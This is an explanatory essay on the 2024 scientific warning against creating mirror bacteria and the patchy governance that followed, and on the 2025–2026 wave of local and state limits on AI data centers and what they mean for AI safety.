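The dispute over solar geoengineering broke out after scientists had built equipment and booked a launch site. Mirror bacteria do not exist yet, and scientists think making them is at least ten years away. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror bacteria, warned against creating them. They believe no one is currently trying to do so.

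The warning about mirror bacteria produced an unusually broad elite consensus against research to create them, but the agreement has almost no legal force. It has also been easy to keep so far, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in the past two years anyway.

### Molecules with a left and a right hand

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but no rotation will make one match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed nucleotides to build DNA.

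A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. On its own, it would live and divide just like an ordinary bacterium. Someone would have to build it, because existing life evolves in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once.

The danger of mirror bacteria comes from how they would interact with other organisms. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The body normally cuts foreign proteins into pieces so that immune cells can examine them. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the warning published in *Science*, cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy animal's immune system usually kills them. Mirror bacteria could get in the same way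 and might then multiply with little resistance.

Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might not be able to eat them. Some common nutrients would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but others have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Few existing antibiotics would work, and protecting every affected species would probably be impossible, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

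Estimates of how soon someone could make a mirror bacterium are rough. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, gives 10 to 30 years. Making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, suggest that $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might bring the date forward.

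### How scientists changed their minds

A 1992 letter in *Science* pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life and urged anyone who wanted to make them to think about this first (Smith 2025, *Opening remarks*). But nobody studied the risk thoroughly, and experts' first guesses were often reassuring. The geneticist George Church initially told *Wired* in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people (forum post, *biological risk from the mirror world*), but he later signed the 2024 warning.

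Meanwhile, public funders treated mirror cells as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $4 million to researchers who wanted "to design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells." Chinese and European funders also paid for related work. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool," because a mirror cell would start a second tree of life.

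Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies the risks of biotechnology, had vaguely wondered whether mirror cells might be dangerous. When it began to look possible to make one, he took his concerns privately to biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy, which funded research on threats to humanity. In 2024 a working group examined the question in detail. It included people who build synthetic cells, as well as immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists, who knew much more about what a mirror cell might do if it escaped. Most of the group doubted at first that the risk was serious.

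That December they published the warning, with Adamala as first author, alongside a 300-page technical report. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be allowed, and that funders not fund it, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the argument in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to Cuéllar and colleagues. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, according to Particle News' *scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, and scientists met again in Manchester in September. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting signed an entreaty against creating mirror life. Another international conference took place in Singapore in September 2026, Chernenko reported.

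The number of meetings makes the agreement look more independent than it was. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit with 11 of the warning's authors on its advisory committee, convened some of the discussions and asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop in September 2025. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that mainstream public agencies funded the early research, while philanthropies concerned with humanity's long-term survival have been associated with the alarm. The German review is better evidence than another meeting with many of the same people would be.

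### Why the warning was persuasive

People tend to trust a warning more when it goes against the interests of whoever gives it. In the 1950s, Edward Teller's claims about Soviet cheating supported the nuclear tests that his own laboratory wanted. By contrast, Adamala and colleagues argued against work that several of them had wanted to do, and they were well placed to judge how feasible it was. They gave up little, since a mirror cell was still far off and they could go on building ordinary synthetic cells. Virologists who study dangerous pathogens often have much more to lose, including grants, staff and half-finished experiments.

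The benefits of mirror bacteria were also small. Scientists had once hoped to use them to make mirror molecules, but the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that better chemical methods have made that unnecessary. The other motive, he said, is "just that it's a challenge." A scientist who accepts this can oppose the project without thinking a catastrophe is likely, because even a small chance of one outweighs the satisfaction of solving a hard problem.

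The authors also asked for no new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Some of these molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At a British roundtable in January 2025, experts said that regulators should treat single molecules differently from anything that can copy itself. The Government Office for Science (2025) warned in its summary that banning all of the research could end beneficial work.

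Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, also co-founded a company that works with mirror proteins. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he described mirror molecules as very useful and not very dangerous, and mirror bacteria as the reverse. Oehm has a commercial reason to want the public to distinguish molecules from bacteria, but the distinction is sound. It also gave companies like his a reason to support the warning, because a public scare about "mirror biology" in general could have hurt them.

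One critic told the campaign site GMWatch that focusing on a hypothetical danger decades away let scientists avoid harder questions about the origin of COVID-19 and the regulation of gain-of-function research. Another called the statement "virtue signalling." Giving up an organism that nobody can make is easier than stopping an experiment already under way, so other fields may not agree as easily, but this has no bearing on whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous.

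### What restrains anyone today

No government had announced a policy response to mirror life by July 2026, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The American policy on dangerous virus research, issued that month, is probably broad enough to cover a mirror bacterium, but only where federal money is involved. Some people have proposed a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

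Several funders have acted on their own. In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy published a statement on why it would not fund research toward mirror organisms, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has also refused to fund it. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Among international bodies, a UNESCO committee has gone furthest by recommending a precautionary global moratorium, but its 36 independent experts can only advise.

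The main measures differ in what they ask and in how much force they have:

| Measure | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Private funders' refusals | no grants for creating mirror organisms | covers only the funder's own money, and the funder can change its mind |
| UKRI guidance, 2025 | attention to possible misuse | does not rule out funding |
| Asilomar entreaty, 2025 | no mirror life unless research shows it would not pose severe risks | a promise by the people who signed |
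| UNESCO committee | a global moratorium | advice to governments |
| UN scientific advisers' brief, March 2026 | clear red lines and a global forum | advice to the UN and its members |
| National Academies workshop, published 2026 | nothing, since participants sought no consensus | none |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of mirror molecules low but said mirror life could threaten humanity. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet declared even a narrow moratorium, covering only research specifically meant to create mirror life.

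Funding is the most promising place to apply pressure for now. If a mirror bacterium would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, very few organizations could pay for one, and pledges from those few not to do so would cover most of the plausible projects. Cuéllar and colleagues want as many funders as possible to join, especially the largest, so that researchers cannot find another backer. *Mirror Life Threats*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, proposes using an existing agreement, the Bio Funders Compact. Its members promise to review the safety and security of projects before funding them, and to check afterward that researchers follow good practice.

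Funders' pledges will become less effective if mirror life becomes cheaper to create, and the UN advisers expect continued progress to make it both cheaper and simpler. More people could then try, and one group that ignored the agreement could be enough to defeat its purpose, because a single mirror bacterium could reproduce and spread.

A 2026 editorial in *The Economist* argued that voluntary rules would not be enough this time, because biotechnology is much larger, more profitable and more international than it was in 1975. The Polish version, Interia's *Trwają prace nad "życiem lustrzanym"*, urged every capable country to stop funding such work and then ban it, whoever pays for it. It also called for suppliers to report suspicious orders and for AI developers to stop their public models from helping. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many experts at first thought self-regulation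 might be enough. Many of them changed their minds after working through scenarios in which it failed.

### RAND's plan: openness and China

The most detailed plan for governments comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments cannot wait to see how the technology develops, because there would be few reliable early signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want every country, laboratory or group that could make mirror life to choose not to.

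They expect that someone might try anyway for one of several reasons:

- disbelief in the scientific warnings;
- confidence that safety measures could control the organism;
- hope that it would make a controllable weapon.

Shared risk assessments could weaken all of these motives, so the strategy begins with scientific cooperation between the United States and other scientific powers, above all China. Governments would then add measures that make mirror life less attractive, along with monitoring, verification and deterrence. Because laws and treaties take years, Kalra and colleagues want officials to start on them now, alongside international talks.

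They favor openness because secrecy would not work. The materials and skills are available in many countries, so no government could keep the technology to itself. A secret American program, even a defensive one, would also give other governments reason to suspect a weapon and start their own programs. For the same reason, they advise against an effort limited to American allies, which could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

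The boldest recommendation is that the United States promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. Countries want to match each other's nuclear weapons, but a country gains nothing by making a second mirror bacterium. There is also no prize for building one alone, as there is in Katja Grace's game about AI, so refusing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

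This reasoning fails for a government that thinks it could vaccinate its own people and use mirror bacteria against everyone else. If the risk assessments are right, that government would be seriously mistaken, because it could not vaccinate its forests and farms. But the strategy depends on persuading it of that in time. An American promise would also be hard to verify, so China might reasonably ask for more than a statement.

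Some signs suggest that cooperation is possible. Chenli Liu, who heads a large institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen, signed the 2024 warning. He and the president of the European Research Council are two of the four leaders of the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. They serve as individuals, so their participation does not bind their governments. In Geneva, an audience member asked how the rest of the world could make a dozen capable countries keep their promises. Two speakers pointed to the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, which they said countries followed because they broadly benefited from it.

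### How sure are scientists of the danger?

Nobody has tested a mirror bacterium, so the case against it relies on experiments with molecules and on reasoning from ordinary microbes. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system is weak. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Perrin also thinks that several common antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects drug-resistant natural microbes to be far more dangerous than mirror bacteria.

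There are other reasons for doubt. The sugars that help immune systems tell their own cells from foreign ones vary in handedness between species, so immune systems may cope with mirror bacteria better than the simple picture suggests. British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect normal cells, according to Chernenko. At the National Academies workshop, one participant said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing, and another said that natural barriers might stop anyone from making a mirror organism (*Mirror Image Biology*, 2026).

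Perrin's point about antibiotics is reassuring mainly for people who can get them. Doctors could treat many patients, but nobody could treat wild animals or a continent's crops, where much of the feared damage would occur. Early computer simulations by Fady and a colleague also suggested that few existing antibiotics would work. The immune question is less settled, and Fady wants scientists to test it next.

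The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for experiments on how immune systems and antibiotics interact with mirror molecules. It is selective about the questions it funds, because some answers could also help someone make a mirror organism. The results could greatly raise or lower estimates of the danger, but they cannot fully settle it, since a living, multiplying bacterium may behave differently from a few of its molecules in a test tube.

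For now, uncertainty about the risk is not a good reason to make a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who would create one, which is reasonable when the benefit is small and the harm could be irreversible. The exact size of the risk matters much more for research that has real benefits but might make mirror life easier to create.

### Where to stop

Scientists agree most easily about the final step, building a mirror cell, which none of them can do yet. Much of the dispute over earlier work concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. A mirror ribosome could make useful drugs more cheaply, but it would also be a major advance toward a mirror cell. WHO notes that some scientists consider it a red line.

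Participants at the National Academies workshop disagreed. Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be the place to stop, while Joel Schneider pointed out that large technical obstacles might remain between a ribosome and a living organism. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund wanted clear milestones at which researchers would pause and review the evidence. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk.

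Adamala and colleagues proposed a later limit that would prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would also consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. A similar idea would let companies sell short pieces of mirror DNA but not anything close to a genome. Fady would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if no one ever put them into a cell.

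Oehm argues against drawing the line just before the disaster, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. An earlier line leaves a margin for mistakes and cheating, but it also stops more research that would be useful and is harder to defend while the danger is uncertain. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists will want to protect their own projects, so governments should consult other people too. Regulators still need those scientists, because they understand best which projects are harmless.

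As with the virus-hunting program DEEP VZN, stopping is easier before many people depend on the work, so the best time to set a limit may be before any company builds its business on a mirror ribosome. Zakaria says many people involved still feel it is too early to act. She asks them to say in advance what evidence would show that it was time to act.

### Warning people without giving them ideas

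Publicity could attract people who would misuse mirror bacteria. A government or terrorist group that had never heard of these bacteria can now read that leading scientists fear them more than almost any other microbe. Joseph Rotblat kept quiet about the atomic bomb in 1939 for a similar reason.

Silence would have carried a serious risk, however. The people closest to making a mirror cell were well-meaning scientists with public grants, and many of them had no idea that it might be dangerous. A private warning could have reached some of them but not every student or funder who might take up the project later. The idea had also been in print since 1992, so the authors could not have kept it secret.

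The difficulty of the work made publicity safer. A malicious reader in 2024 could not do much with the warning, because nobody knew how to make a mirror bacterium and any attempt would have needed large investments and major technical advances. But the warning will still be available if the work becomes easy, so publishing it was a bet that scientists and governments will put better controls in place before then. Researchers can also explain why something is dangerous without explaining how to make it, though a 300-page technical report has to include some detail so that other experts can check it.

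How people describe the danger matters too. Kalra and colleagues ask American officials to avoid statements that could create mistrust or start a competition. Parker and colleagues recommend using analogies carefully. Comparing mirror bacteria to the atomic bomb, for instance, conveys how serious they are but could also suggest that they would make a country powerful. Cuéllar and colleagues use the comparison to argue the opposite, that mirror bacteria probably would not give their owners the advantage that nuclear weapons did. Headlines about the end of all life go beyond the evidence and could make the scientists look foolish if immune systems cope better than expected.

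Publishing was probably the right choice here because it reached the people most likely to do the work, and they were willing to listen. For a danger that one person could create in a few weeks with ordinary equipment, the same publicity might do far more harm than good.

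## AI data centers: limits adopted because of power, water and land

Scientists agreed not to make mirror bacteria before any business depended on them. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is already a very large business, and the United States has not banned the research. But since 2025, many American towns and several states have limited data centers, the enormous buildings full of computer chips that companies need for this research. They are mostly concerned about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland.

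On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The results will probably delay some construction, but they have had little effect so far on the few sites where companies train their most advanced models. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to welcome the limits.

### Why a town can get in the way

A company trains an AI model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers. Running the finished model for customers, known as deployment, also takes chips. A company with more computing capacity can train larger models, try more experiments and serve more people.

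The industry measures a data center's capacity by the electricity it uses. Twenty-five megawatts is roughly what 20,000 American homes use. The two data centers that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI runs near Memphis have an estimated combined capacity of 1,000 megawatts, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

Cities and states have powers over data centers that officials can use without having any opinion about AI. A city council can decide what people may build on a piece of land, though it can't tell a company what to teach a model. States issue pollution permits and can halt connections to the electric grid. Both can offer or withhold tax breaks. Henry (2026) reported in *Lame duck data center legislation?* that in 2025 Ohio gave up almost $1.57 billion in sales tax on data center equipment and materials, nearly 12 times what officials had expected.

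Residents can also propose a ban without their council's support. In Trenton, Ohio, which has 8,197 registered voters, a petition to amend the city charter to ban large data centers had 336 valid signatures. The council refused to certify the petition, but the state supreme court ordered the amendment onto the ballot, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

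Data centers fit half of the pattern that Sandberg found in successful bans, because they are large, expensive and hard to hide. But no single authority decides whether to allow them, and a town that rejects one may be next to a town that wants the tax revenue.

### How the opposition grew

Many of the early fights were about secrecy and haste. In 2025, commissioners in Piqua, Ohio, approved a $1 billion data center for Meta by an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings (WYSO, *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers*, 2026). People in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800, heard about a large project that September, less than a month before construction began. In November, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) described data centers as an influence on elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia.

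Restrictions multiplied in 2026. In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban in Monterey Park, the first in California (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Maine's legislature voted to stop permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support. New York became the first state to impose a pause, stopping environmental permits for up to a year for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. By late July, at least 100 localities had moratoriums (Brookings, 2026, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*). Ohio alone had 125 by the election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

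The biggest reversal came in Texas. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called the state "the epicenter of AI development." On August 3, 2026, he stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid and ordered audits of their effects. In September he told the state's environmental agency not to issue them permits until the audits were complete. Data center projects then waiting for a connection would have needed more than 400 gigawatts in total, about enough to supply the whole southern United States, according to La Razón's *Centros de datos en Texas enfrentan futuro incierto tras victoria demócrata* (2026). Companies would never have built most of these projects, but the requests show why the grid operator was worried.

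Conservative ranchers and farmers joined left-leaning environmental groups in the campaign, PBS News reported. They share a concern about drought, pollution and shrinking farmland.

It is often hard to tell whether opponents stopped a project or it failed for other reasons. Ottawa, Kansas, canceled the sale of land for a 300-acre data center after residents organized against it, but the developer had also failed to submit the agreements the city required. In Urbana, Ohio, new zoning rules and a moratorium clearly blocked a proposal by Thor Equities. The company sued and has offered the city $50 million to settle. If the city rejects the offer and loses in court, it could owe more than $100 million, so a small town takes a financial risk when it changes the rules after a developer has applied.

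### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Some members of Congress want a federal moratorium because local rules cannot cover the whole country. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, 2026, with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

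The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. The bill would stop even work already under way, which makes it much stricter than most local measures.

The halt would last until Congress passed laws to do several things:

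- have the government approve AI products before release, to ensure that they do not threaten people's health, their rights or "the future of humanity";
- prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it produces;
- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment;
- let affected communities reject a data center;
- end subsidies and require union jobs.

The bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

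The findings in Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders's moratorium bill quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out." Few other restrictions on data centers mention extinction. When the sponsors announced the bill in March, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber, and Brookings found in July that it had gained little support. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has since called for a national moratorium too.

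### What voters approved on November 3

The 41 measures were in ten states, with more than half in Ohio. *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*, in The Straits Times, cites another count of at least 45. The margins averaged 49 percentage points, according to the political scientist Barbara Trish in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*. The Ohio results below are from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and the Kansas result is from O’Shea Becker's *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*.

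| Type of limit | Where | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| No data centers above 25 megawatts | Trenton and six other Ohio cities | 61% to 80% |
| No data centers above 7.5 megawatts | Urbana, Ohio | 77% |
| No data centers at all | Hubbard, Granville and Upper Sandusky, Ohio | 76% to 82% |
| None above 25 megawatts for ten years | Ottawa, Kansas | 72% |
| A public vote on each very large development | Grove City, Ohio | 55% |
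| A financial guarantee from developers who want tax breaks | Perry, Ohio | 87% |

Other places chose temporary halts, such as 180 days, to give officials time to write rules. One Kansas measure set its limit by water instead of power. It imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Voters also punished officials by recalling three commissioners in Piqua and the mayor of Urbana.

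The campaign lost only in Harwood, where about three-quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow industrial development. The data center there was already under construction. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had opposed the measure, and a councilman warned that the developer might try to detach its land from the town and take the tax revenue with it.

Most of the measures exempt smaller data centers. A limit of 20 to 25 megawatts is meant to allow normal data centers and keep out giant campuses. Critics call these thresholds arbitrary and hard to measure, according to the National Law Review, which also notes that state law often protects projects already approved. Existing data centers may become more profitable because they face less new competition.

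Trenton's ban affects data center projects differently. It blocks a plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data center and puts in doubt a 250-megawatt site that the developer Prologis is already building, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). It probably won't affect another Amazon campus under construction nearby. The city of Piqua did not know whether its new limit would apply to the Meta project.

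A limit on each site also allows companies to build many small ones. Jessica Christopher, who wrote the Ottawa ordinance, suggested that developers put 25 megawatts in Ottawa, 25 in the next town and 25 in the one after that. Amazon would need 40 such towns to replace the Trenton plan. That would be expensive and slow, but companies can do much of their deployment work at separate sites. A large training run is harder to split up because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

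### What the new governors want

State governments can stop far more construction than towns can, and the election replaced several governors. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and plans to block all new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. She wants companies to hire union labor, stop using nondisclosure agreements, give up their subsidies and prove that households will not pay more for power or water.

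Texas's governor-elect told CNN that the state needed to "stop what we are doing with data centers" until the protections existed, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) reports that the length of the pause on new data centers will depend on negotiations with the legislature and on her legal powers.

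Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has promised a moratorium on data centers only if developers fail to meet requirements on costs, union labor, transparency and the environment. "We are open for business, but we're not for sale," she said after winning, according to K99.1 FM's *Governor-elect Dr. Amy Acton speaks on plans for Ohio following election win* (2026). Conserve Ohio wants a full moratorium of at least 12 months, and one of its organizers called Acton's version "political doublespeak" in WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The group is collecting signatures for a 2027 vote on a statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. It had about 150,000 signatures in mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000.

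Georgia's next governor, also a Democrat, campaigned for tougher oversight. The winning Democrats generally gave few concrete details, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*.

The first votes and decisions after the election were milder. On December 1, about 1,000 people voted in Clarksville, Arkansas, where opponents had forced a referendum on bonds for a $6.6 billion data center. About 65% approved the bonds, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). As in Harwood, construction had already begun. The developer had recently given $150,000 to the local schools, and one opponent thought this had helped win people over. North Dakota has another local vote on December 15.

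In early December, Leavenworth County, Kansas, chose to regulate data centers rather than ban them. Developers will have to limit noise and plan for removing their equipment when a data center closes, according to KCUR's *Kansas livestock producers and Leavenworth County seek to rein in data center* (2026). Governor-elect Cindy Holscher has proposed a temporary statewide moratorium.

### How much computing is at stake

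The investment bank Evercore ISI estimates that over 40% of planned data center capacity in the United States would be in Texas, Georgia or Ohio, according to the Hindustan Times article. New limits in those states could affect this capacity, but many of the projects already have approval and will go ahead. Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, guessed on election night that 25 to 35% of the next year's construction could be at risk.

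Companies are taking the threat seriously. The next morning, senior leaders at OpenAI discussed whether they would have to lower expectations for the company's 2027 capacity. Anthropic had already warned investors that moratoriums could delay or prevent construction of facilities it needs.

But companies can build elsewhere. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) quotes an industry spokesman who hoped Ohio would not go so far as to "send us to other states." Musk responded to the American election by saying that data centers in space looked "pretty appealing." When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, construction continued in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

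The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI but has spent a year and a half correcting claims about data centers, argues that limits on construction mostly hurt deployment. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from local opposition, and he knows of no local restriction that has blocked one. If chips are short, a company can also give training priority and make customers wait or pay more.

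An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose the country has 100 units of AI computing capacity and companies plan to add 60 over the next year, at a rate of five a month. Based on the Evercore estimate, 24 of the 60 would be in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Half of those already have approval, and new state limits stop the other 12 for the whole year. Companies had planned to use 48 units for training at the end of the year and the rest for deployment, and they keep the full 48 for training despite the limits.

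| | Capacity after a year | Construction delay | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 160 | none | 48 | 112 |
| 12 units stopped, half rebuilt elsewhere | 154 | about 5 weeks | 48 | 106 |
| 12 units stopped, none rebuilt | 148 | about 10 weeks | 48 | 100 |
| National halt on unapproved projects (30 units) | 130 | 6 months | 48 | 82 |

In the second row, companies lose a tenth of their planned growth. They can absorb this without reducing training by cutting deployment by about 5%. Even the national halt does not reduce training in the first year, though deployment falls by more than a quarter.

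The limits would probably slow training at least somewhat, because deployment brings in money that pays for training and researchers use finished models to help with their experiments. Limits that last several years would have a larger cumulative effect, and statewide rules could reach the training sites that town votes have missed. OpenAI is building in Texas and planning another massive site in Georgia. But factories could keep making chips during a pause in construction, so companies could catch up quickly once the pause ended.

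Masley cites a much smaller estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley does not explain the calculation. AI progress also depends on better methods, so a ban should slow it less than it slows construction. But if the estimate describes a typical state, it is too low for Texas, which has about a quarter of the planned construction.

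### Should people who fear AI welcome the limits?

The direct argument for the limits is that a delay gives governments time to make AI safer. A few weeks would not be worth much unless officials used them. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, asks what lawmakers would do with the time. Under the Sanders bill, construction could resume only after Congress had passed a law on the safety of AI products. The local measures and the Texas plan don't set out any use for the time.

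Supporters can also argue that data centers have made millions of people pay attention to AI. In a national exit poll, 56% of voters called data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice for Congress. One reader of Purser's essay defended the bill as a way to build a coalition, because it takes worries about jobs and the environment seriously while introducing people to the larger risks. The reader compared this coalition to the campaign for more housing, which unites developers, free-market enthusiasts and socialists who otherwise strongly dislike each other.

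However, that attention is mostly on the buildings. Masley cites a poll by the news site Heatmap in which people explained in their own words why they opposed data centers. Very few gave a reason related to AI safety. People angry about their power bills may be willing to hear about other dangers, but they have not asked for rules on AI models.

Purser objects that a moratorium tries to slow AI indirectly, by regulating buildings to limit computing. A building permit does not show whether a company has tested its model. She would rather regulate the technology directly, with mandatory tests of frontier models by a stronger government institute and legal protection for employees who report dangers.

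The two kinds of rules could coexist, but Masley worries that they will compete. If one candidate wants to ban data centers and another wants strict safety rules for AI companies, voters may think the first is tougher. A politician who has supported a moratorium has already "done something about AI" and may feel little need to back a second bill. This is plausible, though Masley says he is unsure. The Sanders bill avoids the problem in theory by putting both demands in one law, but it also includes many others, and Purser thinks that combining so many makes each less likely to pass.

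AI safety could also become a partisan cause. So far, opposition to data centers is less partisan than most issues. Trish cites a mid-2026 survey in which 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed having them in their communities, and both conservative Edgewater, Florida, and liberal Alhambra, California, voted for bans. National politics looks more partisan. The Trump administration strongly supports construction, Musk spent nearly $500 million on the midterms, mostly for Republicans, and two of the country's best-known progressives lead the moratorium bill. Republicans who would vote against a data center in their own town could still come to see AI regulation as a Democratic project. Some on the left also dislike the bill. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues that a moratorium would probably concentrate wealth further.

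Displacing data centers could make the work done in them harder to oversee. Large campuses are easy to find, which would help any government that wanted to inspect training runs. Masley warns that some of that advantage would be lost if companies were pressured to scatter computing into smaller buildings or into space. American officials also have less influence over companies if they build abroad. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this with its export ban, but Purser objects to making other countries copy American labor and environmental rules to get chips. She also thinks long-lasting export controls push countries such as China to develop their own chips.

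Masley considers the backlash against data centers neutral to somewhat negative for safety. His main exception is a national moratorium combined with strict export controls to keep China from catching up, which he thinks might be good policy. The Sanders bill comes close to that combination.

The limits may also disappear once developers deal with the complaints that led to them, as opposition to nuclear tests weakened once most of the fallout stayed underground. Shortly after the election, an industry group published a "Good Actor Pledge" with seven commitments, including paying for their own power and using less water. The industry's trade association hopes to persuade Ohio communities to remove their bans. Developers could meet Hinojosa's conditions in the same way, and none of those conditions concerns what AI models can do.

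The local limits are a weak safety measure with modest direct risks. Most of their possible benefit and harm depends on how they affect national politics, and it is too early to know that. A national law like the Sanders bill could matter much more, but it has little chance in the current Congress.

### Arguing from reasons one does not hold

Someone who fears an AI takeover but cares little about a town's water supply could still campaign against a data center there. Whether the campaign is honest depends on what the person says.

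Voting for a limit deceives nobody, because voters don't have to give a reason. Joining a coalition is also honest if each member is open about its own motives. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented their bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity," according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office. They also talk about jobs and electricity bills, and nothing suggests they are insincere. Purser complains that Sanders's statement put the environment and power costs first and AI safety last, but listing sincere reasons in that order is a choice of emphasis and doesn't deceive anyone.

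Telling neighbors that a data center will dry up their wells is different when the speaker doesn't believe it. Masley thinks many popular claims about water are misleading. He cites a very influential headline about a data center "guzzling" water and leaving taps dry, when the problem in the story came from the data center's construction, not its normal operation. He also rejects the claim that each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water.

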